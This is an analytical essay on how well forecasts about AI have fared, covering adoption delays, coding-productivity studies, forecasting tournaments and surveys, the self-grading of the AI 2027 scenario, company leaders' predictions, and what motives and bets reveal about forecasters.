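AI 2027 also argues that a superintelligent AI could overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This may be true, but such an AI can't speed up anything that is supposed to happen before it exists, which includes nearly all the scenario's claims about work.

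Patel gave a version of the argument that applies to weaker AI. He told Amodei that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people use it as an excuse when a model isn't good enough. An AI can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that has checked one copy can deploy as many more as it likes. Hiring people is far more trouble, yet employers do it all the time and pay workers more than $50 trillion a year. If AI could do the work, Patel reasons, companies would find it easier to take on than new staff. So slow adoption may show that today's AI is less capable than its test scores suggest. Amodei answered that the delays are real, and that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast".

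As an invented example, suppose a medical AI needs 18 months for trials and approval, then 12 months to be connected to hospital systems, then 18 months for staff training, or four years in all. If AI made the connecting and training ten times faster, those 30 months would become three and the total would fall to 21 months. Making them instant would save only three more months, because trials and approval would still take 18. AI that helps with its own adoption could therefore more than halve the delay, but hospitals would still wait well over a year to use it.

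### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for such delays, since programmers adopted AI early and record nearly all their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI already. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

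| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and release it.

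They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model has a single stage and gives equal weight to code (C) and human effort (H), both of which equal 1 without AI:

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays the same, output rises by 24% when AI multiplies the code by 2.8, and by only 26% when AI produces unlimited code. But if AI also makes people twice as effective at reviewing and releasing, the 2.8-fold increase in code raises output by about 127%. This supports both sides of the argument about delays, because a bottleneck can hold back almost all of a gain, and the gain can then arrive suddenly once the bottleneck is removed.

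More software doesn't necessarily mean more use of it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in major online stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The share of apps that hardly anyone used went up. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which.

The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most, and it measures quality only indirectly. Developers also chose for themselves whether to use AI, though the researchers checked for this in several ways, such as running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science* by another team, found an even wider gap with a different method. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this raised programmers'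 quarterly output by only 3.6%.

### Jobs and economic growth

The effects on employment are harder to see. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that the effects in labour surveys and official data were modest compared with those in experiments, probably because labour markets adjust slowly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviewed newer work up to early 2026. Among the studies it covered, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't related to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. Other researchers found the overall mix of occupations broadly stable.

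The American result points towards the turmoil that AI 2027 depicts for junior software engineers, but the Danish one suggests that something other than AI may be the cause. A forecaster can therefore predict this kind of event correctly but be wrong about why it happened.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to predict AI's effects on the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in standard medium-term forecasts. The researchers then asked them to assume rapid progress, with AI better than people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, economists predicted growth of 3.5% a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts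 attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

The AI 2027 team, by contrast, expects AI to radically transform the world within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the sun. It says so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two teams in Asterisk. The economists may be relying too heavily on past growth, since no earlier technology could do most human work. But the AI 2027 team has no past case to support growth on the scale it expects.

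Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, not about how soon it will exist. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved. Projections from economic models also vary widely. One projects that AI will add 1.5% to American output by 2035. An OECD estimate for the most exposed countries is 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which compounds to 4 to 14% over ten years.

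### Amara's law

People often summarise this pattern with Amara's law, that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is usually attributed to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, for about two decades from the early 1970s. The idea is older. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

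The part about the short run fits some of AI's effects. Hinton was too early in expecting radiologists to become unnecessary, and Kokotajlo expected too much propaganda by 2026. But that part doesn't fit AI's abilities, which most forecasters underestimated, or the number of chatbot users, which even Kokotajlo underestimated.

Nobody can test the law's long-run part on chatbots yet, because ChatGPT is only four years old. The evidence for AI as a whole is mixed, since Aaronson's colleagues underestimated the twenty years ahead of them and Simon overestimated the twenty ahead of him. The law also has a selection problem, because people quote it about technologies that eventually succeeded, such as the internet, and forget those that disappointed in the long run too, such as supersonic passenger flight.

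This rule is almost useless for forecasting because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. That lets critics dismiss any early predicted date and enthusiasts excuse any missed one.

### Why politics is harder to predict

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay allows a fair comparison between technology and politics, since one person made both kinds of prediction at the same time. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, went through the results on 1 December. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an advantage over the market.)

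| Prediction in *What 2026 looks like* | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents | Technology | Right |
| The largest training run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Technology | Right |
| By 2023, revenue can repay training runs that cost over $100 million | Business | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Use | Right |
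| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Culture | Right |
| AI propaganda surges | Politics | Mostly wrong |
| The internet splits into ideological territories, such as a Christian one | Politics and culture | Wrong |
| Censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Politics and culture | Mostly wrong |
| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Politics | Probably wrong |

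Narayanan and Kapoor reached much the same verdict in their guide. They called the technical predictions "eerily accurate" but said most of the social ones got even the direction of change wrong. They say Kokotajlo conceded this.

The table exaggerates a real contrast. Three of the five successes concern business, use or culture. Kokotajlo also foresaw the conflict between the United States and China over chips, which is a political success. The four failures aren't independent, since they all seem to follow from the mistaken belief that AI would soon become very good at changing people's minds.

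AI 2027 contains a clearer political miss. In the scenario, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to a group led by a single company. Nardo points out that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Outsiders can't see everything the Chinese government plans, but the scenario did not depict three rivals releasing their own models. By Kokotajlo's own rule for short-term geopolitics, readers should have doubted this claim from the start.

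Nardo argues that forecasters such as Kokotajlo earned their reputation by taking steadily rising graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. That method can't show how Democrats will come to think about the risk of extinction from AI, who most influences Trump's views on it, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo expects such questions to increasingly affect how AI develops, so past success at predicting AI's abilities will count for less.

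Nardo's argument is persuasive for decisions that depend on a few people. A single leader can start or cancel a nationalisation in a day, whereas a benchmark score reflects the work of thousands of researchers and hardly changes when one of them changes their mind. The argument is weaker for social changes that build up gradually, such as growth in AI companies' revenue or in the public's concern about AI, which forecasters can extrapolate like any other trend.

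Nardo also thinks predictions are becoming less precise, because AI 2027 gave wide ranges of dates and two endings, whereas the 2021 essay described a single future. Politics explains little of this change, since the wide ranges come mostly from the forecasters' disagreements about technical matters, such as how good an AI has to be before it can replace programmers.

Politics can also change when AI gains new abilities. Nardo observes that the AI Futures Project treats the political response as outside its models, and the team's forecast of SAR in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, so a reader has to account for that possibility separately. If the chance of SAR in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 48% (0.6 × 0.8). The forecasters' graphs help estimate only the first figure, because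 the chance of a slowdown depends on what a few governments decide.

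## What graded forecasts show about overstating and understating

Since 2022, several groups have asked people for numerical forecasts about AI and later compared the answers with what happened. Most of these forecasters expected AI to score lower and earn less than it did, but they overestimated public concern. Some company leaders also promised abilities that didn't arrive on time. AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, though its error was far smaller than the twenty years that Novella suggested adding.

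### How to score a probability

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Checking it takes dozens of forecasts at each probability level, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The Brier score grades a single forecast. It takes the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it:

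Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was certain and wrong. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached it, so the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. Both scores are much worse than 0.25, and they are close together even though the experts gave the event almost four times the probability. Scoring in bits, as Greenblatt did for Amodei's prediction, puts the experts ahead by log₂(8.6 / 2.3), or 1.9 bits.

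Graders can also check the range a forecaster gives around a date. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that AC, the AI that could replace a company's programmers, would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. If AC arrives in December 2027, both ranges will contain it, but Kokotajlo will deserve more credit because he put more of his probability near that date. If it arrives in 2035, only Lifland's range will contain it.

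### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, and four of those produced the biggest surprises about AI. The table gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened, as reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

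| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, the test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Anyone who failed to foresee that in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

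The same people were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 32 times as much, and the median expert 60 times. These forecasters didn't consistently underestimate new technology, so a reader can't correct for their errors by expecting everything to arrive sooner.

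Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

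### What 421 people expected of 2025

The next large test attracted people whom critics would expect to exaggerate. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports on a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Most of them came through the organisation's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Epoch AI published the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

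| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, on fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, on computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, on basic computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, on very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
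| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts look very good, and the one for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but this owes a lot to respondents who answered after hearing about OpenAI's model o3. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and it scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that the median forecast from before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the date people were forecasting.

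The large miss on Cybench arose because some respondents thought companies wouldn't publish high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts unwelcome attention. These respondents may have judged the models' skill fairly well but overestimated the companies' reluctance to publish.

Even these enthusiasts expected only about half of the revenue that the companies earned. Part of the error came from the survey form, which gave OpenAI's figure for August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4bn. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, from $4.7bn to $16bn. The same growth from $6.4bn would have given $22bn, so the outdated figure accounts for around $6bn of the $14bn shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than respondents expected, almost fivefold in a year.

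Respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models. They gave a 60% chance for computer security, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the question about weapons, where respondents doubted that a chatbot could give much useful help to a beginner.

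The forecasters predicted about three times the actual level of public concern about AI. Some expected job losses and worries about safety to push AI up the list of national problems, but it hardly rose in 2025. Epoch AI's author suspects that many just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%. The forecasters did best where they could extend a published series of scores.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, started in mid-2025, so most of its questions are still open, but AI has already exceeded some of its forecasts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round in November and December 2025 in which experts predicted the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed,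 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

A reader's comment on that article makes the jump look smaller. This part of the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added perhaps two to what AI could already solve. The experts were still much too cautious, since 14% of 15 problems is about two, but one test this small is poor evidence of how far AI had advanced.

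In the round of April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the round opened. Three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon had kept doubling at the rate METR found in November, it would have passed both medians within three weeks of that result.

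The panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver, on which 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's average barely moved. Superforecasters, the more sceptical group in 2022, now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, with a median of 2047 against 2050.

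Those two dates apply only if most of the panel agrees at some point before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median panellist considers 80% likely. On that condition, the median view gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050, so someone who holds both median views gives it only a 40% chance by then (0.8 × 0.5).

### The largest miss

Almost all forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. Less than two years later, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*, reported on a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

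That is 28 years early, but a median doesn't show how much chance the researchers gave to earlier dates. If they thought a solution equally likely in each year that the problem remained open, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about 4% by November 2026. The median also depends on how analysts process the answers. In earlier surveys in this series, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps involve judgement, and different choices could have moved the median by some years, but hardly from the 2020s to the 2050s.

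Other groups did somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people took part, and the question is stricter than LEAP's, since the AI has to work independently and a journal has to publish the proof.

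A sceptical forecast on the same website was right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. The 73 forecasters settled on 1%, which earned them a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. OpenAI announced its fluid-flow result 14 months after that deadline. Forecasters can score very well by correctly predicting that an event won't happen by a given date and still be unprepared when it happens later.

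Mathematicians were also surprised by OpenAI's release of October 2026. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected their comments. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Critics of AI 2027 use the same phrase, but Santens had applied it to something that AI was about to do.

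AI researchers have tended to underestimate progress in the last few years, but they haven't always done so. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, looking back after ChatGPT's release, found that at first sight the group had got the overall pace "just right". Forecasters who now shift all their dates earlier could overstate progress if it slows.

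### Grading AI 2027

A scenario gives a whole timetable rather than the separate numbers a survey produces, so it needs a different grading method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario with a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario. It is 1 if a quantity is on schedule and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. If the scenario has something happen after 10 months and it takes 16, the multiplier is 10 / 16, or about 0.63.

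In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, but the figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category instead because they considered computing power less important than what AI can do, and this gave lower results, between 58% and 66%.

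The multiplier turns the scenario's dates into new ones. AI 2027 reaches superintelligence in about December 2027, which is 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the pace, this takes

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months

and superintelligence arrives in May 2029. The table applies the same calculation to the scenario's three main milestones.

| Pace | Superhuman coder | AI that surpasses all human AI researchers | Superintelligence |
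|---|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | March 2027 | September 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | June 2027 | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | November 2027 | July 2028 | November 2028 |
| 65% | March 2028 | January 2029 | May 2029 |

These dates assume that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future, so they moved the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, placing it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

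A preliminary count in July raised the overall figure to 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70 to 90%. New data explain part of the rise, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also left out the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. One of these was a clear miss, so the August range isn't strictly comparable with the 65%, though dropping expired predictions makes sense when the aim is to find out how far along the timetable the world is now.

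| AI 2027's prediction | What happened | Compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18bn in 2025 | About $20bn | Slightly faster |
| The same rate reaches $38bn in September 2026 | About $65bn | Much faster |
| AI agents that use a computer struggle to find many users | They did | On time |
| Leading company is worth $500bn in June 2025 | October 2025 | Slower |
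| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Slower |
| American rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months | A closer race |

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken line on the AI 2027 website.

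*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, grades the SWE-bench prediction more favorably than the forecasters did. It gives scores of 80% for August 2025 and 82% for late September, and calls the forecast "remarkably close". The higher scores probably come from letting the AI make several attempts. Epoch AI put the best score at only 80.9% even at the end of the year, so "slower" is the fairer verdict.

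The 17% figure for research uplift, which Second Thoughts emphasized, is a pace multiplier for how fast uplift grew, and doesn't mean that uplift had reached only 17% of the expected level. In comments on the Second Thoughts article, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in April 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had put uplift at 1.25 and predicted 1.55, a rise of 0.30. They later conclude that it started at 1.00 and is now 1.30. Uplift has risen by the full 0.30, but measured from the original estimate of 1.25 it has risen by only 0.05, which is 17% of the forecast rise. The forecasters overestimated uplift in April 2025 but were roughly right about how fast it would grow.

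Their largest error in August was about how much the public would care about AI, and the AI Digest survey had an error in the same direction. They suspect they chose a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year before. They may be right, but a forecaster who picks a measure in advance has to accept the result.

A pace somewhat below 1 is about what the authors should have expected, since they presented the scenario as a fast case and most of them had later median forecasts. It is a good result for this kind of forecast, but it covers only 2025 and 2026, before the scenario's dramatic speed-up in AI research. Kokotajlo gave the multiplier little weight. A multiplier of 75% put AC in mid-2027, but he moved his own date only one month earlier.

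### Company leaders and sceptics

In October 2026, Todd compared the AI forecasting records of company leaders, experts, superforecasters and himself over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were generally too optimistic, though by less than their critics assume. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

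Todd graded his own forecasts more strictly than many forecasters would. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90bn at the end of 2026, but it was already $100bn in July. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

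Todd's rule about company leaders is hard to prove wrong, because it can triple any deadline. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, which was 20 months away. Tripling that gives him until April 2029, but the guess was plainly wrong when judged by its original date. AI Forecast Ledger also marks as missed a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Amodei's claim about 90% of code was another miss on its natural reading. The leaders' record is good for predictions about test scores and mathematics but much worse for predictions about work, where customers' habits and organisations matter more.

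Company leaders' boldest predictions haven't come due yet. The LEAP white paper observed in 2025 that nearly all of its panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel's forecasts have since proved too slow on several points, but that doesn't show that the warnings were right.

Sceptics have made dated predictions too. Lunt, a critic of AI 2027, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 AI wouldn't outperform most AI researchers or programmers or substantially speed up software projects. Those predictions are still open. He also expected that AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs by then "except by accident". In a reply on Lunt's post, Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, listed his disagreements but accepted this last prediction as more likely than not. If mathematics counts as science, both underestimated AI,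 which proved them wrong more than a year before the end of 2027.

### Who chooses the questions and who grades them

Nearly all the questions in these studies are about benchmarks, which affects the result. Researchers build a benchmark when AI can do a little of something, and replace it once AI can do nearly all of it, so questions about current benchmarks concentrate on skills that are improving quickly. Questions about household robots or driverless lorries might have produced a different balance of errors, as the questions about hydrogen did in 2022. Progress was also unusually fast during Todd's 18 months, and he published just after the most surprising results.

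The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has a longer record and covers more subjects. Its authors have made about ten predictions a year since 2018. Of the 69 they have graded, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. They never edit a prediction's wording afterwards, and they print a reason for every verdict.

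The forecasters still grade themselves, and their success rate depends heavily on how partial hits are counted. It would be 48% if all 13 partial hits were counted as misses and 67% if all were counted as hits. For the predictions made in 2025, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, the rate could range from 20% to 70%. The predictions also come without probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. A 48% success rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance, but poor if each had a 90% chance.

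The authors' main weakness was timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1bn on training a single model within a year. This also came true, but after the deadline. They made the opposite mistake about humanoid robots, expecting investment to tail off when it didn't. In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would do and 38% each on geopolitics and investment.

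The AI 2027 team chose the lower average when it graded itself, which shows that self-grading doesn't have to be lenient. But the team also helped publish the results of the AI Digest survey, whose questions were meant to track a worldview like the team's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. It would also help if someone other than the forecaster chose the questions.

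Even a fair grade on benchmark forecasts doesn't show how useful AI has become. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Revenue doesn't fit this view well, because it has grown faster than either group expected. The Second Thoughts writer replied, in his exchange with Kokotajlo and Lifland, that revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for one that can do what the benchmarks suggest. Both points seem right, since customers are paying for something they value, but not as much as they would if AI could replace most of their staff.

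### Records, motives, inside access and bets

A reader who can't check a long-run forecast can't yet judge it by the forecaster's short-run accuracy. The organisers of the 2022 tournament compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view about AI catastrophe. This was a weak test, however, because few of the 38 questions were about AI.

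In the AI Digest survey, too, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. One reason is that forecasters who agree about scores can still disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, while Lifland expected it around 2031. They disagree mainly about how much can be inferred about real work from a rising score.

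A good record counts for more when the new question resembles the old ones. Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, which is a good reason to take her benchmark forecasts seriously, but she underestimated the time horizon a year later. Her earlier long-range model failed because of one input. According to Alexander's review of that model, quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, it was close on spending and on the price of computing power, but assumed that better methods would improve AI's efficiency by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes AI about 4 times as efficient, and 200% makes it 243 times as efficient.

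Kokotajlo's correct predictions from 2021 deserve some weight, especially those about the direction of technology. He is known for predicting early dates, but two of his timing errors were dates that were too late. In the Astral Codex Ten post introducing AI 2027, Alexander points out that Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI victories over people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both came in late 2022.

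Motives matter because they affect what someone would say if the claim were false. Suppose that an ability has a 20% chance of arriving within a year, and that a company leader would announce it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't, since announcements attract investors. After the announcement, the chance is

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 27%

If a disinterested engineer would make the announcement only 10% of the time when the claim is false, hearing it from the engineer would raise the chance that the claim is true to 69%. The leader's motive makes the announcement weak evidence for the claim, but not evidence against it. People imply otherwise when they dismiss a forecast because its author will profit. Critics have something at stake too, since someone known for doubting AI loses face by conceding.

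In *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, a defender argues that Kokotajlo's motives look better than a chief executive's because he left OpenAI over its approach to safety. Gyges replies that resigning proves that a person seriously disagreed with the company on at least one matter, but not that they gave up its other assumptions. This is a better objection than the charge of greed, because someone can be sincere about AI's dangers and still have absorbed a company's optimism about AI's abilities.

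The same closeness to a company can also give forecasters knowledge that outsiders lack. When the AI Digest survey opened, outsiders were forecasting FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. OpenAI's o3 passed those scores three weeks later. Some people at OpenAI must have known about the model, which put them a year ahead of the outsiders on this question. Insiders know much less about whether hospitals or law firms will change how they work, so their access should count for more in forecasts of test scores than of jobs.

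A bet shows whether people believe their forecasts only if the odds give a sincere forecaster a reason to accept. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten challenged someone who gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 to accept odds of 3 to 1, winning $3,000 if it arrived and losing $1,000 if it didn't. At exactly 25% the expected gain is zero (0.25 × $3,000 − 0.75 × $1,000), so a sincere forecaster had no reason to accept. The challenger also proposed to judge the bet by whether office employment collapsed, but the original claim was about AI intelligent enough to do the jobs. A forecaster could be right about AI's ability and still lose the bet because companies were slow to use it.

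Marcus made a more informative bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They listed ten difficult tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20 / 22) to break even, which suggests he was very confident, but the money goes to charity either way, and some people would give that much to draw attention to a question they care about. For Marcus, the bet makes sense at any chance of winning above 9%, so it's weak evidence of how doubtful he is.

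Bets work worst for the most dramatic claims. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone in 2030 can't collect the winnings, and someone who expects superintelligence to make everybody rich has little use for them, so refusing to bet doesn't show that either is insincere. The sceptic can solve this by paying up front if the other side agrees to repay a larger sum should the date pass and the predicted event not have happened.
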